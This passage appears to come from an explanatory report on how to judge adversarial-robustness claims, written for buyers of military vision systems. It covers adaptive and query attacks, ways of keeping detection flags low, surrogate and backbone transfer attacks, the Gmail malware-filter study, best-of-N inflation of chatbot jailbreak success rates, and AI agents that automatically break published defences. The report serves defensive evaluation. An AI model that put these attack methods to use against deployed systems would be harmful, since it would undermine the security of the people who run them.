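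The 2018 results are history, but the symptoms that Athalye and colleagues described still help a reader to spot a failed search. Besides a success rate that levels off below 100% at very large budgets, they are:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that cannot use the gradient succeeds more often than one that can.
- Random changes within the budget cause failures that the gradient attack missed.
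- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.

A buyer can check a supplier's own results for most of these. Finding none proves little, because Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not catch every case.

### Adaptive attacks

A tester designs an adaptive attack for the particular defence under test. The treatment of rounding above is an example, because it makes sense only for a model that rounds its inputs. AutoAttack is not adaptive, because it applies the same four searches to every model. Its creators describe it as a complement to adaptive attacks.

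SABRE, a defence that cleans up an image before a network classifies it, appeared at a major security conference in 2024. It was reported to cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a budget of 8/255. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) pointed out that SABRE's results were impossible. The defence reportedly kept about 93% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture grey. On a speech task, its reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.40% under a seven-step PGD attack.

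The cause was one line in the evaluation code, which replaced SABRE's usable gradient with a rough and much less usable estimate. When Carlini removed the line, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5% with seven steps and to 0% with 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 also fell to 0%.

SABRE went through three revisions in response, and Carlini brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 down to 4% or less each time. One revision rounded the input so coarsely that the gradient was exactly zero, so PGD could not change the input and the defence seemed to keep 90% accuracy. Carlini switched the rounding off while computing the attack and back on for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%. In the last version, following the gradient made the model more accurate, so he reversed the direction of the steps.

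These attacks required someone to read the code and ask why the search was failing, but none needed a larger perturbation budget or much more computing time. The number of steps and restarts therefore describes only part of the effort behind a reported figure. It also matters whether anyone tried to break that particular defence, and whether they had a reason to want the attack to fail.

### The same attack in different software

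Even a well-known attack can be weak if it is poorly implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes three common faults in published tests. Researchers test attacks on different models and use different measures of success. Software libraries contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Some attacks also receive far more computing time than others, for example through restarts or extra tuning.

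To compare attacks fairly, the team ran 102 of them on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and allowed each attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. For each network, the team plotted robust accuracy against the perturbation budget for every attack, then drew a curve of the best result any attack achieved at each budget. An attack's optimality score measures how closely its curve follows this best one, and 100% means the two coincide.

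APGD, a self-adjusting PGD attack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. These are optimality scores, not the share of images on which the attack succeeded. Still, a tester who used the ART version would have found fewer failures or needed larger changes, and would have reported the model as more robust under the same attack's name. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. To repeat a test, a second tester therefore needs the library, its version and the settings as well as the attack's name.

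### Automated attacks on published defences

Adaptive attacks have been scarce partly because they take an expert's time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code, could do the work. An earlier version of the study (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a self-study course, which had rewritten known defences to make them easy to analyse. An agent received the defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images whose changes stayed within a standard budget. It succeeded if the defended model's accuracy on them was less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

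The agent worked in four stages. It got the defended model to run, obtained a gradient from it, checked with a single FGSM step that the gradient was useful, and extended the step into a full PGD attack. Many attempts failed at the first two stages. In the earlier version, the best agent got 31 of the 51 research defences to run, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 that depended on an outdated version of a software library.

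In the published version, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the course versions. The best single model named there, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well break more. Published attacks on some of the defences might also have been in the models' training data, although giving the agents the attack paper helped them little.

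The attempts in the earlier version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price, a buyer can afford to run an automated adaptive attack on every system it tests, and so can an adversary who obtains the code. An agent's failure is only weak evidence that a defence is robust, because the agent may have run into software problems and never tested the defence.

### Attacks through queries

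An attacker without the model's parameters cannot compute the gradient directly but may be able to query the model by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. How much each query reveals depends on whether the system returns scores or only its decision.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on resisting attacks that use scores, defines the attacker's task using a margin, which is the model's score for the true answer minus its score for the strongest rival. The attack succeeds if the margin drops below zero before the queries run out. Suppose the drone model gives a truck a score of 0.70 for "truck" and 0.20 for the strongest rival, "shed". The attacker darkens part of the roof, and the scores become 0.66 and 0.23. The answer is still "truck", but the margin has fallen from 0.50 to 0.43, so the attacker keeps the change and tries another.

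If a system returns only its decision, two slightly different images will usually both be labelled "truck", and the attacker learns almost nothing from comparing them. Decision-based attacks therefore usually start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original image, reducing the difference between the two while keeping the model's answer wrong. The first such attack, in 2018, needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. Later methods cut this to between 100 and 10,000.

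An attacker can also use queries to train an imitation of the model, then attack the imitation. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), this method's success rate rose from 68.79% to 99.32% as the query limit increased from 10,000 to 200,000.

### How success rises with the query cap

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often decision-based attacks succeed under different query limits. The study ran targeted attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, with an L∞ budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

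GuidedRay, the team's own attack, starts with a reference image that the model already assigns to the target class. It compares this image with the original and records whether each pixel value would have to rise or fall to match. It then shifts all the original's values by the same amount in those directions and uses one query to check whether the model assigns the result to the target class. If not, it rotates, crops or recolours the reference image, or adds noise to it, and tries again. Once a set of directions works, the attack reverses some of them in blocks and keeps each reversal that lets a smaller change produce the target class. The attack succeeds if the change fits within the perturbation budget.

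The table compares GuidedRay with HopSkipJump, an established attack, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and on one with adversarial training.

| Attack | Network | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Ordinary | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| GuidedRay | Ordinary | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| HopSkipJump | Adversarially trained | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
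| GuidedRay | Adversarially trained | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

A supplier who tested the ordinary network with HopSkipJump and a cap of 500 queries could report a success rate of 3.5%. Ten times as many queries would have raised the rate to 51.8%, and a better attack would have raised it to 81.0%. Neither change alters the model or the perturbation budget. The low figures for the adversarially trained network show only that it resists these attacks at these query caps, not how it would fare against an attacker who has the gradient or a less specific goal.

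An attacker's other resources, such as reference images, can substitute for queries. On ImageNet, GuidedRay reached 35.6% success with one reference image and 3,000 queries, and 36.2% with 30 reference images and 500 queries. At 5,000 queries, the extra images raised success from 40.2% to 77.4%. These rates look high partly because the ImageNet perturbation budget was 0.2, nearly 13 times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses.

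Some papers report the average number of queries per success, which can hide differences in how often attacks succeed. On CIFAR-10, GuidedRay needed 1,628 queries on average and an older attack, RayS, needed 1,664, but GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images and RayS on 38.9%. The average excludes failures, so an attack that fails on all the hard images can still look efficient. Yuan and colleagues therefore report the average together with the success rate.

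### Queries that raise an alarm

A plain cap treats all queries alike, but many security systems react when they detect something. A website that blocks forbidden images may suspend the account of someone who keeps uploading them. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the model puts it in the class that the attacker wants to escape. They propose counting the attacker's cost as

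cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number of flagged ones, c₀ the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one.

In their tests, at least half of the queries in every existing attack were flagged. On ImageNet, with any wrong answer counting as success, HopSkipJump typically took 3,591 queries to bring the perturbation down to 8/255, and the model flagged 1,789 of them. RayS took only 328, of which the model flagged 244. (The attacker's goal matters a great deal here. When Yuan and colleagues ran RayS on ImageNet with a specific wrong answer as the goal, it never succeeded within 5,000 queries, even at a budget of 0.2.)

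Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned several attacks to avoid flags. Decision-based attacks often need to find the point where the model's answer changes between the original image and an altered one that escapes detection. The usual method is to test the midpoint, discard half of the range and repeat. Locating the point to within a thousandth of the range this way takes about 10 queries, roughly half of which are flagged. The attacker could instead start at the altered image and move towards the original in steps of a thousandth of the range, stopping at the first flag. That takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. A coarse search followed by a fine one takes at most about 63 queries and raises two flags.

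In the worst case, advancing in small steps takes 990 more queries than halving the range and raises about four fewer flags. By the formula, it is the better method only if a flag counts at least about 250 times as much against the attacker as an ordinary query. For the two-stage search, the ratio is about 18.

With this change, RayS needed between 103 and 181 flagged queries to reach a perturbation of 8/255 on three tasks, less than half as many as before, but it made two to three times as many queries in total. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the redesigned attack typically reached 32/255 after 79 flagged queries, where the original needed 172. The trade-off was much worse for attacks under an L2 budget, where the variant with the fewest flagged queries cut them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made hundreds of times as many unflagged queries.

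The team allowed each attack at most 1,000 flagged queries per image, reasoning that a system that monitors its users would stop an attack that exceeded this limit. Other researchers have been slow to count flagged queries separately. Two years later, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) still described existing decision-based attacks as counting all queries equally. A success rate "within 5,000 queries" is therefore of little use for judging an attack on a system that locks the attacker out after ten flagged queries, unless the tester also reports how many queries the system flagged.

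### Several tries at one target

Restarts and queries both give the attacker repeated chances at the same target. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries, 64% in 20 and 99.4% in 100.

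A 5% success rate in a test with one try per target does not show how much more tries would help the attacker. Every target might fail on 5% of tries, in which case more tries would raise the success rate. The test would give the same result if 5% of targets failed every time and the rest never did, but then the rate would stay at 5% however many tries were made. It would also give that result if half of the targets failed on 10% of tries and the other half never did.

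| Chance of success on each try | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every target | 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 10% for half of the targets, 0% for the rest | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| 100% for one target in twenty, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For a given average, the rate after K tries is highest when every target is equally vulnerable. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit if the tries are independent. Finding the actual rate requires attacking the same targets repeatedly and recording the result for each one.

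The tries also have to differ in ways that can change the result. Many image classifiers always give the same answer to the same file, so submitting one altered image 100 times counts as one try. Successive frames from one camera are similar enough that the formula can badly overstate their combined effect.

### One try against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons of attacks on chatbots that ignored the number of tries. They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate probabilities worth comparing, which rules out setting one try against many. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its own probability. Their argument applies to any attack success rate, not only to those for chatbots.

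Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for a rival and concluded that theirs was more effective. The rival's rate came from one response per request. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 chatbot settings, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one. The two rates therefore do not show which attack is better, since an attack that works only once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

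Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with 49 responses under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under most settings, including many that made the chatbot's answers more random, while the rate for the best of 49 rose with randomness. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed on a single try, but it moved a larger number from almost no chance to a small one. The average therefore hardly changed, while repeated tries turned the small chances into successes, as in the first two rows of the table above.

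In another test, a chatbot gave 50 responses to each of 160 requests, which were sent without any attack method. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 31% for a single response from the same model and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, which had about 50 tries. That study used a different judge of success, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition alone seems to account for much of the best method's success rate. The requests also seem to have differed widely in how often they succeeded. If each had succeeded on 31% of tries, 50 tries would have produced at least one success for practically all of them, rather than for 83%.

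Errors in scoring can break the second condition. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes scored as successes) × α + (share of failures scored as successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate of 0.5. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each can still give measured rates of 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Repeated tries increase the effect of judging errors. If a scoring program wrongly records a success in 1% of failed tries, and its errors are independent, then after 100 tries it will record at least one false success on about 63% of the targets that resisted every try.

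### What a query would be in war

To query the model in an enemy drone, the attacker would have to show the drone's camera a truck with an altered roof and learn how the model classified it. The attacker would seldom see the result, because the label and its score appear on the operator's screen or stay inside the drone. Someone on the ground sees at most what the drone does next. If it flies on, the model may have missed the truck, or the operator may have had a more important target. Attacks that need scores are then impossible, and even a decision-based attack, which needs only the label, would have to rely on uncertain guesses from the drone's behavior.

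Each trial also puts the truck at risk. If the model finds the truck, which in the terms of Debenedetti and colleagues is a flagged query, the truck and its crew may be lost. RayS needed 244 flagged queries for a typical image, and the redesigned version still needed more than 100. No unit could conduct such a search under a hostile drone. Units in the field may be limited to a handful of trials, so a cap of 5,000 queries would be far too high to represent field conditions.

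These limits disappear if the attacker captures a working drone or buys one of the same type. Debenedetti and colleagues note that decision-based attacks also suit someone who physically has a device but cannot read the model inside it, such as a phone's login system or a self-driving car. The attacker can feed pictures to a captured drone's camera or processor and read the result, and nobody responds to a detection. At ten pictures a second, 5,000 queries take a little over eight minutes and 100,000 take less than three hours. If the attacker can also extract the parameters, they can use PGD and adaptive attacks.

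An attacker may run millions of trials in a workshop, print the best pattern and have only one chance to use it in the field. To represent this attacker, testers would search without a query cap and then score the chosen pattern on a single try against new footage. A low success rate under a tight query cap applies only to an attacker who has never had the equipment, or whose captured copy no longer matches the model in service.

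## What the attacker is assumed to know

An attacker who captures a drone may be able to copy its model, while one who has only seen it fly has to guess how the model works. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. A black-box attack assumes no access to the parameters, but the attacker may have the training data, a related model or neither. Some researchers call attacks with such partial knowledge "grey-box". Because the same label can cover different levels of access, a test report needs to list what the attacker had.

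### What there is to know

| Item | What it is | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The numerical values that training produced | The exact gradient |
| Architecture | The type, number and arrangement of the network's layers | A design to imitate |
| Training data | The labelled images the model learned from | The means to train a similar model |
| Preprocessing | Cropping, resizing or rescaling before the model reads an image | Knowledge of which changes reach the model |
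| Outputs | Scores, a label or nothing visible | Feedback for query attacks, or labels for the attacker's own images |

An attacker needs the model's parameters, architecture and preprocessing to compute the gradient. Anyone who copies a working model off a device will usually get all three, and then doesn't need the training data. Preprocessing is easy to overlook. If a drone shrinks each frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, details of a roof pattern narrower than about three original pixels largely average out before the image reaches the model.

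### Attacking a stand-in

An attacker without the parameters can train another model, called a surrogate, and attack that instead. If the altered images also fool the target, the attack has transferred. Against the drone model, the attacker would proceed as follows:

1. Collect aerial images like those the target learned from, and label them.
2. Choose an architecture and train the surrogate to find vehicles.
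3. Run PGD on the surrogate, within the perturbation budget, as a white-box attacker would on the target.
4. Show the altered images to the target and count how many it gets wrong.

The success rate on the surrogate shows only that the search worked. The rate on the target also needs a stated denominator. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) divide the target's errors on altered images by the total number of test images. By this measure, a model with a clean accuracy of 73% would show a "transfer success rate" of 27% even if the attacker changed nothing.

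Transfer works to the extent that the two models' gradients point the same way. In the earlier example of a model with 150,528 input values and equal weights of 0.001, a white-box attacker with a budget of 8/255 could shift the score by 4.7. An attacker with a surrogate moves each value in the direction that harms the surrogate. If the target's weight has the same sign, the change harms the target too, and otherwise it helps the target. When a share s of the signs match, the total shift is

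(2s − 1) × 4.7

The shift is zero if half the signs match, 0.47 if 55% match, and 2.4 if 75% match. Real networks are more complex, but the formula shows why a loosely similar surrogate's gradient can be useful and why it is usually less effective than the target's own.

An attacker can also train several surrogates and search for a change that raises their average loss. This change depends less on any one model's peculiarities, so it is more likely to work on a model the attacker has never seen.

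### Five levels of knowledge

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, measured how much each piece of knowledge helped an attacker. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to a clean accuracy of 73% and attacked it with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack. They assumed that an attacker without the parameters would train a surrogate model, and that one who did not know the architecture would guess it wrongly.

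| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack | Approximate attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including parameters | 8% | 89% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 86% |
| Architecture only | 15% | 79% |
| Training data only | 16% | 78% |
| Neither | 18% | 75% |

The success rates follow from the accuracies, assuming the attack corrected none of the model's original errors. Without any of the listed knowledge, the attacker did only 10 percentage points worse. When Zhang and colleagues also blurred the images used to train the least informed attacker's surrogate model, the target's accuracy rose another two points, to 20%.

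These figures are a poor guide to current military systems because the images were tiny, the attack took a single step, and the target had no defence. Zhang and colleagues also note that CIFAR-10 is very uniform, so even the least informed attacker's surrogate may have closely resembled the target, which would have helped the attack. Their report gives no perturbation budget. It also describes the target as having 64 hidden layers in one place and three layers in another, so it is unclear how wrong the attacker's guess was. Zhang and colleagues advised the US Department of Defense to repeat the experiment on its own production models.

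### Much weaker transfer in remote sensing

Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) got a very different result in a study closer to military use, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*. They attacked six models that compare two overhead images of the same place and report what changed, for instance from cropland to buildings. They used PGD with 10 steps and an L∞ budget of 2/255 on each image, and tested the models on four datasets.

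Their attack success rate, unlike the one used so far, is the relative fall in the F-score. The F-score combines the share of real changes that the model found with the share of its reported changes that were correct. If it falls from 75 to 8, the attack success rate is 89%.

White-box attacks succeeded 88.11% of the time on average. When the researchers computed the changes on one model and applied them to another, the average was 4.43%. They do not mention withholding the training data from the surrogates, so this transfer test resembles the RAND condition in which the attacker had the data but not the architecture. The attack in that condition still succeeded about 78% of the time.

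The results varied widely between pairs of models. BGSNet and CPGNet use the same encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features. Attacks computed on CPGNet reached 26.59% against BGSNet, and attacks in the other direction reached 12.76%. Attacks between two models that use different sizes of another encoder reached 10.34% in one direction and 11.54% in the other. The remaining 26 pairs averaged 2.8%.

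The success rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. Against BGSNet alone, it ranged from 0.53% to 26.59% across the other five models used as surrogates. A supplier that tested only the least suitable one could truthfully report a black-box success rate of about 0.5%. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) similarly concludes, for models that detect AI-generated faces, that a low transfer rate may come from a poorly matched surrogate and target and is not in itself evidence that the target is robust.

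Yu and colleagues also warn against treating their low average as evidence of security against black-box attackers. They did not use several surrogates at once, apply methods designed to improve transfer, or query the target. Their perturbation budget was also only 2/255, a quarter of the customary 8/255.

### A malware filter whose model was public

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Gmail's malware detection, which used a network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and choose a specialised scanner for it. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the attachment may go to a scanner that does not recognise the threat.

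Google had published its file-type classifier, Magika, and Gmail was running it with the same parameters, so any outsider could mount a white-box attack. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, and changing five of them made it misidentify 90% of the 1,130 test files. When the researchers allowed only changes that kept the file working, they needed to change 13 bytes to reach 90% on seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, they also got a malicious PDF through the whole system to one of their own accounts, but they had to remove the file extension as well.

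The team then measured how much protection Google would gain by keeping various details secret. When the private model differed from the attacker's only in the random choices made during training, an attack using one surrogate model succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes. As the attacker trained more surrogates, the rate approached that of a white-box attack. A different architecture also made transfer harder, but more surrogates again helped the attacker.

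Hiding which bytes the model reads also sharply reduced transfer from a single surrogate, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 models, each with a different guess about those bytes, exceeded 90% success. An attacker could also send test files and work out the byte positions from the model's outputs, which reduced the number of models needed.

The defence that worked best used a secret key. Before the model reads a file, one round of the AES cipher scrambles each 16-byte block, so the attacker cannot predict how changing a byte will alter the model's input. To attack this defence, the researchers trained 512 surrogate models with other keys. They report that even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to reach a success rate of 20%. Gmail has since adopted the defence, but an attacker who obtains the key and the parameters could still defeat it.

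It is uncertain whether scrambling would work for camera images. Nasr and colleagues suspect it works for identifying file types because file types differ so clearly, and that harder tasks could lose more accuracy. In an earlier test on images, Zhang and colleagues found shuffling the pixels made attacks much less effective but cut the model's accuracy by 20%. Networks recognise objects from patterns among neighbouring pixels, which shuffling destroys.

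### Public base models

A developer can save time and data by starting from a published base model, also called a backbone or pretrained encoder, which has already learned general visual features from a large image collection. The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of images for the specific task.

An attacker can know most of a target model's parameters if its developer started from a public model and retrained only part of it. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* that remote-sensing developers often retrain only the last one or two layers. ResNet-50, a common base model, has about 23.5 million parameters and converts each image into 2,048 numbers. A new final layer that uses those numbers to sort images into ten classes adds 20,490 parameters. If the developer changes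 nothing else, anyone who downloads ResNet-50 has more than 99.9% of the finished model's parameters.

The attacker does not even need to know the task. Arakelyan and colleagues tested what they call a backbone attack, which runs PGD on the base model alone. Let B(x) be the base model's description of the original image and B(x′) its description of the altered one. The attack looks for the change within the budget that maximises

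1 − cos(B(x′), B(x))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. This pushes the description of the altered image away from the original. The final layers of the target receive a description that no longer fits the picture, whatever the developer trained them to recognise.

Arakelyan and colleagues fine-tuned 352 models from 21 families of base models and made about 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and targets. They found that knowing the base model's parameters was about as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about how the target was made. The backbone attack outperformed a strong query attack and often came close to white-box results.

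Bai and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that classify overhead images. Their attack strongly activates a chosen group of neurons in the public model, again without using the target's task or training data. It lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned models by 48% on one image collection and 60% on another.

One base model can also expose several systems at once. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which studies models that classify brain signals, calls this a shared risk because different developers may have privately fine-tuned the same public encoder. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes an attacker who downloads the encoder and tries to force a chosen answer without knowing anything about the later task.

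A shared base model helps the attacker more in some cases than in others. In the remote-sensing tests, attacks transferred between the two models with the same encoder were still far less successful than white-box attacks. The transferred attacks were built on a complete surrogate, whereas a backbone attack targets the shared part directly. More extensive fine-tuning can also move the finished model further from the public one. To measure the risk for a particular system, a tester therefore has to test it using attacks built on its own base model.

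Public training data lets the attacker train a surrogate on the same examples. In the RAND experiment, an attacker with the data and the architecture came within two points of one with full knowledge. The remote-sensing result suggests that the data alone can help much less when the surrogate and target have different architectures.

### What outsiders can reach in deployed systems

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% said that outsiders had both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which a white-box attack requires. The share was 34.6% for attacks that do not need the model itself. Another 25.1% said that outsiders had no access to the training data, inputs, model or outputs.

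A further 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but did not show them the results. An attacker in that position, like one facing a hostile drone overhead, has to rely on attacks transferring from another model. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on attacks without feedback.

In one survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from other organisations. Many systems that appear closed may therefore contain a part that an attacker can download, although the survey did not establish how many of the original models were public.

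The figures cover only access that organisations knowingly gave, so they exclude theft, leaks and captured equipment. They are self-reported, date from April to July 2023 and include no separate results for military systems. About a quarter of respondents left at least one of the main access questions unanswered but are still counted in the total used for the percentages.

### White-box rates as tests and as forecasts

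The main argument for white-box testing is that the model's details may not stay secret for as long as the system is in use. Every drone that carries the model also carries its parameters, and the supplier and its contractors may hold further copies. One captured drone or stolen file can expose all of the parameters, though in Gmail's case nobody had to steal anything.

Replacing the model after a leak would help, but only if the replacement differs enough from the stolen one. Zhang and colleagues considered splitting the training data, training a separate model on each part and keeping the extra models in reserve. Even before any theft, splitting the data three ways left each model with only 10–12% accuracy under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data.

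White-box tests also avoid the need to choose a surrogate. Two testers with different surrogates can get very different results for the same target, as happened with BGSNet, but testers who have the target's parameters can attack it directly. They can also check whether transfer attacks succeed more often than the white-box attack, which would be a sign that the white-box search failed. Testers cannot make this check if the supplier withholds the parameters.

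The white-box rate may be a poor forecast because many attackers will not have the parameters. It also doesn't measure the protection that secrecy provides. Gmail's key makes attacks much harder to transfer, but a buyer who looked only at a white-box test that gives the attacker the key could see the protected and unprotected versions rated as equally weak.

A forecast needs three numbers: the white-box success rate W, the transfer success rate T, and the probability q that the attacker has the parameters. The expected rate is

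q × W + (1 − q) × T

Suppose an attack succeeds 88% of the time when the attacker holds the model's parameters and 4% of the time when it is developed on a surrogate model and transferred. If the attacker has a 10% chance of holding the parameters, the expected success rate is about 12%. If the chance is 50%, the expected rate is 46%. An attack test can measure the first success rate and estimate the second for particular surrogates, but the chance that the attacker holds the parameters depends on espionage, captured equipment and how well the supplier guards its files.

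The expected rate can also mislead when many drones carry the same model, because a leak affects all of them at once. In this example, attacks would succeed 4% of the time before the leak and 88% afterwards, until the operator replaced the model. A commander who planned for a steady 12% would be unprepared for the rate after a leak.

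## Whether small, hidden changes describe real attackers

The customary perturbation budgets limit an attacker to small changes to an image, usually ones a person would not notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether any real attacker works under that restriction. They reviewed well over fifty papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only within an Lp budget. Many presented this as a security problem but rarely discussed a real system or the people who might attack it.

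### Five kinds of permitted action

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by the input they start from and by what the finished input still has to look like or do.

| Permitted action | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect by comparing it with the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
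| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Viewers of the pirated boxing stream want it to work, so they tolerate odd cropping or a wide border, and pirates do use these tricks. Spammers and malware writers have even more freedom because they can build each message or program from scratch.

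The researchers looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found none. Subtlety can help an attacker, who may then deny the attack or use it longer before anyone notices. But if an invisible change fails, the attacker can try a visible one or start from a different input. A test under the standard rules leaves out both options.

### The knocked-over stop sign

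Papers on small changes often give the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car drives past it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone with this aim could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any angle, because there is no longer a sign to detect. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

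Licence plates are a similar case. A computed pattern that makes a traffic camera misread a plate may only send the photograph to a human reviewer, who can read the plate. A spray that overexposes the photograph, if it works, keeps both the camera and the reviewer from reading it.

The easiest attack is what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the model to make a mistake. Many defences make this easier by increasing the model's errors on unaltered inputs. On RobustBench, Madry's 2018 network misclassifies 12.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.2% for the undefended network.

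Whether such a defence is worth having depends on how often attackers turn up. Let a be the share of images that carry an attack. The defended network gets more images right overall if

a × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − a) × (accuracy lost without one)

Madry's network gains 44.0 points of accuracy under attack at 8/255 but loses 7.6 points when there is no attack, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than 15% of inputs are attacked. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, which gains 73.7 points and loses only 1.1, the threshold is 1.5%. Gilmer and colleagues give a threshold of 7.1% for another defence. All these thresholds are based on the assumptions that attackers keep to the tested budget and that all errors are equally serious.

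Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, states in the text that he disagrees with part of this reasoning. In his view, the number of possible errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it against several models. An error that meets those conditions can be dangerous even if ordinary inputs almost never trigger it.

### Hiding a change and measuring it

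The 2018 critique argues that attackers seldom need to hide the change, and that an Lp norm is a bad measure of whether a change is hidden. These are separate claims, though easy to confuse. An attacker could knock over the sign even if Lp norms matched human eyesight perfectly, and 8/255 could be the wrong limit even if every attacker had to stay hidden.

A simple calculation supports the second claim. Suppose a drone image of 224 by 224 pixels shows a white truck, 50 pixels square, on black ground. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes a column of 50 pixels at each end of the truck. Across three color channels, that makes 300 values, each changed by the full range. The shift has an L2 size of √300, or 17.3, and an L∞ size of 1.0. The haze of 8/255 over the whole image has an L2 size of 12.2 and an L∞ size of 0.031. The shift is larger than the haze by both norms, yet few viewers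 would notice it.

A change that is small in Lp norm can also alter what a person sees. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can do this, and Bartoldson's raters found images at 8/255 that no longer showed the original object. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in an Lp norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

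A better measure of visibility would answer the second claim and leave the first untouched.

### Camouflage, decoys, smoke and markings

Gilmer and colleagues mention that camouflage and smoke deceive people as well as machines, but their scenarios are civilian. Their categories can still be used to classify common military acts.

| Act | Kind of permitted action | Does it have to deceive a person? |
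|---|---|---|
| Camouflage paint or netting | Content-constrained: a working truck has to be there | Only if someone watches all the footage |
| Decoy vehicle | Non-suspicious if someone reviews detections, otherwise unconstrained | Only if someone reviews detections |
| Smoke | Content-constrained: the truck is behind it | No, it blocks the view openly |
| Altered markings | Non-suspicious if someone checks the vehicle's identity, otherwise content-constrained | Only if someone checks |

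None of the four requires an image that looks unchanged. The enemy may never have seen the truck before its crew painted it, so there may be no original picture to compare it with. A decoy has to look like a real vehicle rather than like an earlier image.

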